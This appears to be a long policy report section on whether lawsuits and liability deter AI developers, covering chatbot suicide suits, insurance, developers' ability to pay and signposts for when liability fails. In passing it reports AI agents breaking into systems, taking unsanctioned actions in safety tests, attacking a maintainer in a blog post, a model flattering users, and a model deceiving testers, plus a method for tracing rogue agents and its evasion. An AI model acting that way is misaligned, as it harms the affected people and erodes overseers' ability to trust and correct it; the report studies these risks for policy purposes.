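State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and eight other states on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A state that sues over misleading claims usually doesn't have to prove that they caused a particular death, so these suits may avoid the families' main difficulty.

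| Case | Main claim | Product status and causation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, October 2024 | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | App treated as a product for design claims; causation undecided | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine*, August 2025 | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | OpenAI denies causing the death | No reported verdict |
| Seven suits, November 2025 | Wrongful death, defective design, negligence | Disputed | No reported verdict |
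| Florida, June 2026 | Misleading claims about safety | Proof that a claim caused each injury usually unnecessary | No reported verdict |
| Eight states, October 2026 | Misleading claims about safety | As in Florida | No reported verdict |

### Safety changes and their dates

Companies often announced new safeguards within days of a suit:

| Period | Suits, publicity and laws | What the company did |
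|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues, with wide press coverage | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention messages and new limits for minors |
| December 2024 | Two families sue Character.AI in Texas | Three days later it announces a separate model for teenagers |
| April 2025 | Users complain that a GPT-4o update flatters them | OpenAI withdraws the update within days |
| August and September 2025 | The Raines sue; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies; the Senate holds a hearing | OpenAI announces parental controls a week after the suit and launches them on 29 September |
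| October 2025 | California passes SB 243, a law on companion chatbots; senators propose banning such chatbots for minors | Character.AI announces the next day that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Seven more suits; SB 243 takes effect | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages in order to restrict what minors see |

Judging by the dates, the lawsuits probably led the companies to act sooner. But the dates don't show whether the companies were responding to the lawsuits or to the publicity, because newspapers reported the Garcia and Raine cases almost as soon as the families sued. Engineers also couldn't have built all these features in a few days, so some of the work must have begun earlier. Liability may still have motivated that earlier work, since a company's lawyers may expect a suit long before anyone files one.

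Meta is a useful comparison because it had not been sued over a chatbot suicide. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Within about two weeks Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers, and in October it announced parental controls. Bad publicity and senators' anger may therefore have been enough to prompt these changes. However, Meta was already fighting thousands of lawsuits over the effects of social media on children, so it had good reason to expect more.

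Some changes also loosened restrictions. Seven weeks after the Raines sued, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions for adults, saying it had dealt with the serious mental-health problems. Counting only new safeguards would miss decisions like this.

Lawsuits can also change behaviour without anyone paying damages. Garcia campaigned for California's chatbot law, which now lets injured users sue companies that break it. So her suit, which she might have lost, could have led to a rule that applies to every company in the state.

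### What a study of military hospitals found

Medicine offers a cleaner test of whether the threat of a lawsuit changes conduct. For decades, active-duty soldiers could not sue over careless treatment in American military hospitals, but their spouses and children could. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared how the same hospitals treated the two groups.

Soldiers are usually healthier than their relatives, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. Frakes and Gruber therefore also looked at civilian hospitals, where both groups could sue, and at closures of military hospitals, which pushed soldiers into civilian care and gave them the right to sue. They found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, though they describe the evidence as suggestive.

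The threat of lawsuits led doctors at military hospitals to provide extra care, even though the government pays the damages. An AI company's managers don't pay its damages personally either, so they may also respond to lawsuits. But the extra care did not make patients measurably healthier. Chatbot companies could likewise add warnings that help them in court but prevent few deaths.

Other research is more favourable to liability. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable complications gradually became more common in five states after they capped malpractice damages. The two studies found that liability influences what hospitals do, but their results differ on how much safer it makes patients. Both concern injuries that hospitals see often.

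### Why chatbots are an easy case

The chatbot suits come close to the conditions under which liability should work best. The victims are identifiable and have families. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone, and OpenAI had its own copy. An award of $20 million in each of a dozen suits would cost the company $240 million, or about two days of its expected cash burn this year.

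Deterrence can still be strong when each award is small, because the harm may recur many times. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If just 120 people a year won $20 million each, OpenAI would owe $2.4 billion a year. It can also learn from the number of claims whether its safeguards are working, whereas a company that halves a 0.4% yearly chance of catastrophe will probably see no difference for decades.

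The remedies are also cheap for a frontier developer. OpenAI could add age checks and parental controls without taking ChatGPT off the market. But if engineers didn't understand why a model deceived its testers, the only adequate precaution might be to delay its release by months. The chatbot cases show that companies will add features under pressure, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would give up a product.

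Most of the victims in these suits were also customers, so the company had a commercial reason to protect them. A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to a catastrophe because it concerns what a ChatGPT user did to other people. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument when the conversations still exist, victims of a biological attack that began with a chatbot's advice would have an even harder case.

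The records may also be missing, as they would be if the attackers had used a downloaded model. But Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach.

### Decisions to train or release a frontier model

A few developers have held models back, but there is little sign that they did so for fear of damages. The closest example is OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the 2025 suits. The company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because many of them missed it. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after the Raine case and the seven other suits. The lawsuits may have made that decision easier, but the reason OpenAI gave was that very few people still used the model.

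A more important case came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Either would be the kind of precaution that Weil hopes strict liability will encourage.

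Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another reason for the delay. He said no particular incident had prompted it and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes another way to change what companies do, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

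An executive's explanation is limited evidence, because a company that admitted to fearing lawsuits would give claimants a statement to use against it. Anthropic had also become a public company eleven days earlier, and its prospectus disclosed an FTC demand for information, according to Sellers. Fear of liability may therefore have played some part, but nothing in Amodei's account suggests that it was the main reason.

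The developers' recent proposals do not rely on liability either. Amodei's outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how far AI can speed up its own development, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) suggests, though, that Anthropic's position on liability may matter most to insurers. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their calls to rein in AI development that week (Eastland, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems*).

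Anthropic's view has changed since 2024, when it asked California to rely on deterrence instead of taking enforcement action before any harm occurred. *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI* (Rozen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company told the governor that officials should be able to ask a court to block the release of a risky model. Such an order can prevent the harm even if the developer could never pay for it.

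Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft safety bill (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) doubted that the bill would be better than nothing, given how much state law it would override. If the override reached tort claims, victims could lose rights they have today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that some of its ideas about slowing development were too new to put into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

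When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, and Altman and Elon Musk appeared to agree, former White House AI czar David Sacks welcomed the pause but told the companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* responds by asking who pays for the harm that technology companies cause. Sacks's argument would be stronger if existing liability had produced the slowdown, but the companies proposed it themselves and want the government to extend it to everyone.

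### Whether tort law should lead or support

Legal scholars were debating how much lawsuits could achieve even before these families sued. In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in *Lawfare*, a legal publication, that tort law has an important but secondary role. By Weil's account, they see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until the government introduces proper regulation. They doubt that it can deal with very large harms, worry that strict liability would hold back innovation, and think that judges may change the law too slowly. They also fear that some developers would ignore the threat of damages and proceed carelessly.

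Weil replied that tort law should be the centrepiece because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. For climate change, he argues, a tax works better than liability because governments can measure carbon dioxide emissions, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. He thinks liability suits AI better because the danger a laboratory's decision adds is hard to measure, but the harm is more likely to be concentrated and traceable.

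He proposes early legislation to deal with slow judges and compulsory insurance to deal with reckless developers. Developers would need more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. On innovation, he would rather subsidise the kinds of AI that benefit the public than excuse developers from paying for harm.

The two sides also disagree about the Price-Anderson Act, which van der Merwe and his colleagues suggest as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so regulators can write rules that work even if the law caps the operator's liability, but that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, so that they have a reason to look for new precautions. He argues that only strict liability would do this, because negligence law requires companies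 to follow practices that are already well established. He says his opponents agree on this point.

So far, the chatbot record fits the secondary role better. Garcia sued a year before California passed its chatbot law, so tort law filled a gap, and the companies mostly responded with familiar measures such as age checks, parental controls and crisis messages. Weil would expect this response from negligence law and the current mix of other claims. The record is not a fair test of his proposal, because no state has yet imposed the strict liability and punitive damages he wants.

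Weil's climate comparison is harder to defend for the worst harms. A pandemic that starts with a downloaded model may be neither concentrated nor traceable, unlike a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. Weil accepts that liability must be combined with other policies. Tort suits work poorly across borders unless countries enforce one another's judgments, and they may fail if governments take over the laboratories. He also thinks that developers may be unable to protect their models from foreign states, however much they would owe after a theft, and may need direct government help with security.

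### The race for customers and the most confident developer

Trout thinks the race for market share distorts developers' decisions more than a shortage of assets does. This view rests partly on an instinct that Altman and Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of a major accident. That instinct isn't evidence, but a small change to the earlier $500 billion example shows why it could be right.

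Suppose that delaying a model halves the 0.4% yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. The delay costs $200 million in extra testing. It also sends customers worth $5 billion in profit to rivals, who serve them equally well. Let c be the cost of the testing and m the profit that moves to rivals. The developer will delay only if:

Δp × q × min(H, A) ≥ c + m

Even if courts always held a developer liable and it could pay in full, it would refuse to delay, because delaying would save it $1 billion in expected damages but lose it $5.2 billion. Society would gain $800 million from the delay, because $5 billion of the developer's loss would only move to another company. If every rival faced the same liability, they might all delay and m would shrink, but each would still prefer the others to delay first. A rule that bound them all would solve this problem more directly, provided that it covered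 foreign rivals too.

Competition can also make products safer. Trout points out that a company that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts would win customers, so developers have good reason to work on that problem. They have no such incentive to prevent a rare catastrophe. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. These facts are consistent with a damaging race, but they don't show how much of the neglect comes from competition and how much from a belief that the danger is small.

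Overconfidence adds to the problem because the first developer to release a model is probably the one that most underestimates the risk. Suppose the true yearly chance of the $500 billion catastrophe is 0.4%, and each developer is equally likely to estimate it at 0.1%, 0.4% or 1.6%. A model would earn $1 billion a year, which is also its value to society. A developer with the correct estimate expects to owe $2 billion a year in damages and doesn't release the model, but one with the lowest estimate expects to owe $500 million and releases it.

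If each developer has a one-in-three chance of a mistaken release, and five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 87%. This is true even if all five are solvent, well-meaning and certain of being held liable. Developers would soon correct a mistake that caused frequent harms, as a chatbot company can when the number of lawsuits rises. But a developer that misjudges the risk of a catastrophe may get no warning before it happens.

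## Which signposts would show that liability cannot deter?

A government that relies on liability may get no warning that the threat of damages has failed to make developers careful. If it waits for a catastrophe to find out, it will learn too late to act. It needs evidence that it can collect beforehand, and it needs to decide in advance what to do if that evidence shows that liability is not working.

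### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed a method for this while helping the US Army to plan for the decades after the Cold War. The Army had been extending current trends into a likely future, which stopped working once the Soviet Union collapsed. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start instead from an existing plan and ask what it takes for granted. Their method has five steps:

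1. Find the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan.
2. Work out which events could plausibly make each one fail within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in how vulnerable an assumption is.
4. Choose shaping actions, which usually protect an assumption.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

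Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the last two steps with the example of a driver whose car has been unreliable before an important dinner. The driver can take the car to a garage, which is a shaping action, or join an auto club that rescues stranded drivers, which is a hedging action.

Royal Dutch/Shell used signposts when it was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed gas prices would stay high, but prices could collapse if Western Europe dropped an informal agreement that limited Soviet suppliers to 35% of its oil and gas markets. Shell's planners listed people who might open up the Soviet economy, including the politician Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, which gave Shell an early warning.

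A useful signpost has to be unambiguous and hard to fake. One Army workshop imagined that the United Nations might replace the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would be weak evidence of that change, and even several would be open to dispute. Similarly, one well-traced AI incident doesn't show that victims can usually trace harm. Developers supply much of the evidence about their own incidents and could fake it, so audited accounts, court records and victims' logs are better sources where they exist.

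The important assumptions behind liability are that victims can trace a harm to a developer and prove it, and that somebody can pay. A law that requires developers to keep their logs is a shaping action, because it helps keep the first assumption true. A law that forbids certain releases is a hedging action, because it would still work if no victim ever won a case.

### Nine signposts and their readings

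No source sets warning thresholds for these measures, so all the thresholds in the table are this report's own proposals, even those that use a number from another source.

| Signpost | Measure | Warning threshold | Reading in December 2026 | Data source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or missing tracing | Share of serious incidents that someone traces to a model and reveals within 90 days | Below 50% | 60% of five known cases; true share unknown | Incident reports, victims' logs, staged tests | Longer log retention; log searches for victims |
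| Dependence on self-disclosure | Share of traced incidents that needed the developer's own records | Above 75% | 100% of the traced cases among those five | Incident reports | Independent access to logs |
| Claims lost on causation | Share of decided injury claims that fail on causation | Above 50% of at least 20 decisions | No verdict in the leading chatbot cases | Court records | Presumptions of causation; proportional liability |
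| Open-weight capability | Months before an open-weight model matches a hosted model's dangerous ability | Under 12 | No agreed measurement | Government and independent tests | Safety rules before weights are public |
| Payable assets | Payable assets plus insurance, divided by a $100 billion loss | Below 1 | Anthropic: 1.2 to 1.9, or 0.36 in a bad bankruptcy. OpenAI: probably below 1 | Company accounts | Compulsory cover; minimum assets; a backstop |
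| Asset separation | Share of a group's assets in the company that trains or runs the model | Below 50% | Unclear for xAI within SpaceX | Company filings, loan registers | Make the parent company liable |
| Insurance limits and exclusions | Largest AI liability policy that a frontier developer can buy | Below $2 billion | Up to $300 million reported for OpenAI; exclusions spreading | Insurers' filings, prospectuses | Compulsory cover; shared incident data |
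| Caps and shields | Laws that limit what strangers can recover | Any cap below the stated loss with no fee or fund in its place | No federal shield; a Senate draft would override state AI laws | Bills and statutes | Repeal the cap or charge for it |
| Unchanged releases | Share of developers that delay, restrict or withdraw a model within a year of an award above 1% of their value | Below 25% of at least four cases | No such award | Court records, release announcements | Direct rules on release |

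Two signposts, dependence on self-disclosure and insurance limits, have crossed their thresholds. There are no useful measurements of three others, which are claims lost on causation, open-weight capability and unchanged releases. These should be measured, because they may also have crossed their thresholds.

The $2 billion insurance threshold is a tenth of the coverage Trout thinks insurers could feasibly supply. Limits on liability in developers' contracts are also worth watching. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid it in the previous twelve months.

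Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to decide who will monitor each signpost, since the best monitor is often outside the organisation that made the plan. A securities regulator could track developers' assets, state insurance regulators could track exclusions, and a government AI institute could test open-weight models. Nobody currently has the job of combining these findings.

### Working out whether a developer could pay

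The payable-assets ratio depends on the loss that a government wants developers to be able to cover, so it has to state that loss first. The ratio is then:

payable ratio = (cash and saleable assets − debts that rank ahead − bills due first + insurance) ÷ stated loss

Anthropic has roughly $200 billion in cash and investments, $6.2 billion of debt, and $70 billion of computing and other bills due within a year. Its insurance limits are not public, but even if they match the $300 million reported for OpenAI, they would add little to what it could pay.

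Whether customers stay matters much more. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to media reports that Williams cites. At that rate it would take in about $67 billion a year, nearly enough to pay the $70 billion but not its other costs as well. Most of the cash could therefore go to victims if customers stayed, but if they left, Anthropic would have to pay the $70 billion from its cash.

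Bankruptcy would be worse, because suppliers' claims for broken contracts would compete with victims' claims. If suppliers could resell none of the $441 billion of computing capacity in Tully's count, the denominator would become the stated loss plus that amount.

| Stated loss | Customers stay | Customers leave, but the company survives | Bankruptcy, with no capacity resold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 9.7 | 6.2 | 0.42 |
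| $100 billion | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| $500 billion | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

A regulator should publish the whole range and explain why the columns differ, because the first column alone would reassure people about a $100 billion loss and the last alone would alarm them about a $20 billion loss. It should also recalculate after any large fall in AI shares, because investors' willingness to provide more money can disappear within weeks.

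A ratio below 1 means that victims will go short, but liability may still deter the developer. For deterrence, the top of the fraction should be everything that shareholders could lose, up to the size of the loss. A precaution is then worth buying if:

q × (amount shareholders could lose ÷ stated loss) ≥ cost of the precaution ÷ its value to society

The $150 million precaution in the earlier example was worth $1 billion to society, so the right-hand side is 0.15. If courts hold developers liable half the time, shareholders must have at least 30% of the loss at stake. For a $500 billion catastrophe that is $150 billion, as before, which is far below Anthropic's market value. For the $16 trillion pandemic it is $4.8 trillion, slightly more than Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are worth together. So liability could persuade Anthropic to take a precaution with this ratio of cost to benefit against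 the $500 billion catastrophe, but not against the pandemic.

### Working out how many incidents anyone traces

The result of the tracing measure depends on which incidents count as serious, when the clock starts, and what counts as tracing. Suppose an incident is serious if an AI agent broke into someone else's system, tried to, or sent false information to the authorities, and the clock starts on the day of the event. The incident counts as traced if, within 90 days, somebody has confidently identified the model's developer and the victim or the public knows who it is.

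Five incidents from 2026 have dates clear enough to use. Three of the five, or 60%, pass: Hugging Face (11 days), Medicare (83 days) and Philadelphia (at most 83 days). Anthropic's January break-in fails because the company found it only in August. The probing of the Education Department's website fails because nobody has confidently traced it.

With a limit of 60 days, the share would be 20%. If the clock started when the developer discovered its own involvement, as it does under California's reporting law, the record would look much better. The Philadelphia case would then take 11 days instead of 83. If only the "critical safety incidents" in that law counted, there might be no incidents to measure.

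The 50% threshold is based on how tracing affects q, the chance of liability. If half of all incidents are traced in time, and courts hold the developer liable in 70% of those, q is 35%. Even a developer that could pay any award would then skip precautions worth less than about three times their cost, and poorer developers would skip more.

A larger sample would not necessarily give a more accurate figure. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) coded 18 cases in which AI agents departed from their instructions or rules, grouped into 16 entries. They had high confidence in 13 entries that an autonomous agent was responsible, but their sample could include only incidents that someone had noticed and disclosed. In 11 entries, the evidence came from the developer alone, apart from some press coverage. The only entry with low confidence involved an agent, run by an anonymous member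 of the public, that published a blog post attacking a software maintainer.

Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that such a sample cannot show how common these incidents are. Nearly all the records lack the number of times agents had the opportunity to misbehave. The exception is a set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution might help here. Suppose that developers search their logs and find 40 serious incidents, while outside investigators independently find 20, and 8 incidents appear on both lists. The outsiders found 8 of the developers' 40, or a fifth, so their 20 are probably about a fifth of the total:

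estimated total = (40 × 20) ÷ 8 = 100

The two lists contain 52 different incidents out of an estimated total of about 100, which leaves about 48 that neither group found. If someone traced 30 of the 52 in time, they traced 58% of the known incidents but only 30% of the estimated total.

Even that estimate is probably too optimistic, because both groups tend to find conspicuous incidents. Their lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low. Developers' logs also don't cover models that people run on their own computers.

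Staged tests would avoid some of this guesswork. A government institute could run harmless agents against volunteers' systems, using several companies' models and some open-weight ones, and see how many the volunteers and investigators identified within 90 days. The institute would know the right answer in every case, including the ones nobody noticed. The tests would have to be realistic, though, and their timing would have to be kept secret from the developers.

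### Readings with more than one explanation

A shortage of lawsuits could mean that products are safe, that victims cannot tell what harmed them, or that claims are too small to be worth bringing. Counting incidents as well as suits helps to distinguish these explanations. CSIS cites Stanford AI Index figures showing 362 AI-related incidents in 2025, up 55% from the year before. Lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 137% over about the same period, so victims in general are not giving up on the courts. But many of these lawsuits are copyright cases, in which the claimant knows whom to sue, so they are weak evidence about rogue agents or biological attacks. A regulator should compare suits with incidents separately for each kind of harm.

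Incident counts have their own biases. The main public databases rely on news reports or voluntary submissions, and developers have little incentive to share what they find, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the databases' totals as a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, since so much goes unreported. News coverage also favours large companies in English-speaking countries, a limitation *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges in its own sample of 1,901 incidents. A small foreign developer may therefore have few recorded incidents either because it is careful or because it gets little press coverage.

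Private negotiations don't appear in lawsuit counts either. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed by September. If the companies settled privately, OpenAI would have paid for harm without adding to the number of lawsuits.

Insurers can exclude a risk as much because they know little about it as because it is dangerous. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of whether insurers can cover a risk. By CSIS's account, generative AI failed three and had difficulty with five. It failed one because the largest possible loss is too big, and another because insurers cannot see how their customers use AI, which is a lack of information rather than evidence of danger. In a survey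 of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, most answers rested on opinions rather than data.

What insurers now cover suggests that they exclude AI risks because they lack information. AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, offers a cyber policy extension to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not to those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Developing a model is no safer than using one, but a developer can show the insurer how the model works. If insurers resumed cover once they had better data and the right to inspect developers, that would be a sign that they had excluded the risks for lack of information. If they inspected a developer thoroughly and still refused to cover it at any price, that would be much stronger evidence that the risk is uninsurable.

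A court may reject a claim because the evidence has disappeared or because the chatbot made no difference. Only the first shows a weakness in liability, so lost cases with complete records should be counted separately. Companies also tend to settle the strongest claims before a judge can rule, which leaves weaker claims to be lost and makes the count harder to interpret.

Even a complete record may not explain an agent's behaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid had high confidence in the explanation for an agent's behaviour in only one of their 16 entries, an academic experiment on pricing. In July Anthropic blamed its security-test incidents mainly on operational failures, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing this. Such uncertainty would weaken a negligence claim that depends on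 what the developer should have fixed, but it would matter much less under strict liability. If claims fail mainly for this reason, replacing negligence with strict liability might be enough.

A developer that keeps to its release schedule after a large damages award may be ignoring the award, but it may also have fixed the problem already, or the award may have concerned something else. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, for example, concerned pirated books, so it is little evidence of whether damages would delay the release of a dangerous model. Comparing the developer with rivals that had not paid an award would help, but the comparison could miss a deterrent effect if the rivals also became more careful after seeing one company lose.

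### Slow deterrence and failed deterrence

Some signposts that look bad now would improve if courts and insurers had more time. The leading chatbot cases have no verdicts yet, judges disagree about whether software is a product, and few insurers have experience with AI. Liability can still deter while these questions are unsettled, because a developer may take care now to avoid paying damages years later.

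Delay weakens the incentive, though. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, an award it expects to pay in ten years counts for 39% of what it would if due today. That has the same effect on the company's decision as cutting the chance of liability from 100% to 39%. The managers who made the decision may also have left by then.

Other signs of failure would remain however long the courts took. An attacker who wipes a downloaded model from his computer leaves no conversation for a court to examine. A developer with $5 billion cannot pay a $500 billion award, and a statute that bars a claim will bar it until the legislature changes the law. A useful test is whether the victim would recover damages if she had ten more years and unlimited money for legal fees. If she would, liability is slow, but otherwise it cannot work for that kind of harm without some repair.

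The distinction matters less if a catastrophe could arrive before the slow system is ready. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking how soon an assumption could fail, how well planners could see the failure coming, and how long a response would take. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, while AI developers replace their best models every few months. If compulsory AI insurance took even three years from the first bill to the first policy in force, a government that waited for clear proof of a shortfall would go three years without protection. A government should begin its response whenever that response would take longer than the likely warning time.

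### Signposts that only a catastrophe would reveal

Several of the most informative readings would come after the disaster that they were supposed to help prevent:

- how much of a bankrupt developer's money its victims received, after suppliers and lenders had made their claims;
- whether insurers paid or spent years disputing what their policies covered;
- whether investors rescued the developer or fled from the whole industry;
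- whether Congress capped the claims, as it did for the airlines after the September 11 attacks;
- whether investigators could connect a biological attack to a chatbot's advice;
- whether other developers changed their releases after seeing one of them ruined.

The signpost for unchanged releases belongs mostly to this group because it depends on a very large award. An award above 1% of Anthropic's value would exceed about $14 billion, and a court is unlikely to order one until a model has done enormous damage. We will learn sooner whether plaintiffs can prove causation in ordinary injury cases, such as suits over suicides, but those cases will reveal little about whether a pandemic could be traced to a model.

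Tracing tests, balance sheets, policy limits, corporate structures and new statutes can give a warning before anyone is hurt. They can also substitute for some of the evidence that would otherwise arrive only after harm. A regulator could ask a developer to show, contract by contract, who would be paid if it went bankrupt after a $100 billion award. Insurers could state in writing whether a policy would cover a specific hypothetical attack. The answers might be wrong, but a refusal to answer would also be informative.

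### Matching the response to the failure

The right repair depends on which assumption has failed:

| | Somebody can pay | Nobody can pay in full |
|---|---|---|
| Victims can trace and prove the harm | Rely on liability, and speed up the courts | Compulsory insurance or minimum assets, with a backstop for victims |
| They can't, but better records would help | Record-keeping, log searches and easier proof | Both sets of repairs |
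| No record could exist | Direct safety rules | Direct safety rules, with a fund for victims |

Record-keeping rules should cover the period before anyone notices an incident. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers would have committed them to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable". Developers that have already deleted their logs may be able to reconstruct very little.

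Victims also need a way to search those records. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a method for agents that are still active. An authority, such as a police force, plants a distinctive signal in something the agent will read, for example an unusual reference code in a reply to a suspected scammer. It notes the time and asks AI providers to search a short window of their logs for the code. A match identifies the session and the account behind it.

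A criminal could filter out strange codes before they reached the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use signals that carry information the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject and page layout, so the criminal can't remove the signal without also removing that information. In their experiments, the method was reliable against several kinds of evasion. It depends on the provider's honesty and on reaching the agent while it is active, and it doesn't work if the criminal runs the model on his own machines.

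If the developer cannot pay, a government can require it to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets. Economic theory does not settle which is better. Trout cites work suggesting that asset requirements may suit companies that mainly control how likely an accident is, while insurance may suit those that mainly control how bad it becomes. A developer does both, since its tests affect whether an agent escapes and its monitoring affects how quickly someone stops it. A minimum of $100 billion in assets would exclude most companies, whereas insurance could let a smaller one continue if an insurer judged it safe.

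Neither requirement could cover the losses from a $16 trillion pandemic or help when harm can't be traced. A public backstop could compensate some of the victims, but it would encourage developers to take care only if safer developers paid less toward it.

When neither kind of repair works for a harm, a government has to regulate the developer's conduct directly. It could require tests for dangerous biological abilities before a company publishes a model's weights, secure containment for agents during hacking tests, or a court's permission to continue after a serious warning. Officials would need enough expertise to write sensible rules, and they could make expensive mistakes, but the rules would not depend on the developer being able to pay or on anyone being able to trace the harm.

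Even direct rules apply only within a country's borders, so no domestic law can recall the copies once a company abroad has published a dangerous model. A government would then need agreements with other countries about future releases, and better protection for the hospitals, laboratories and water systems that someone might use the model to attack.
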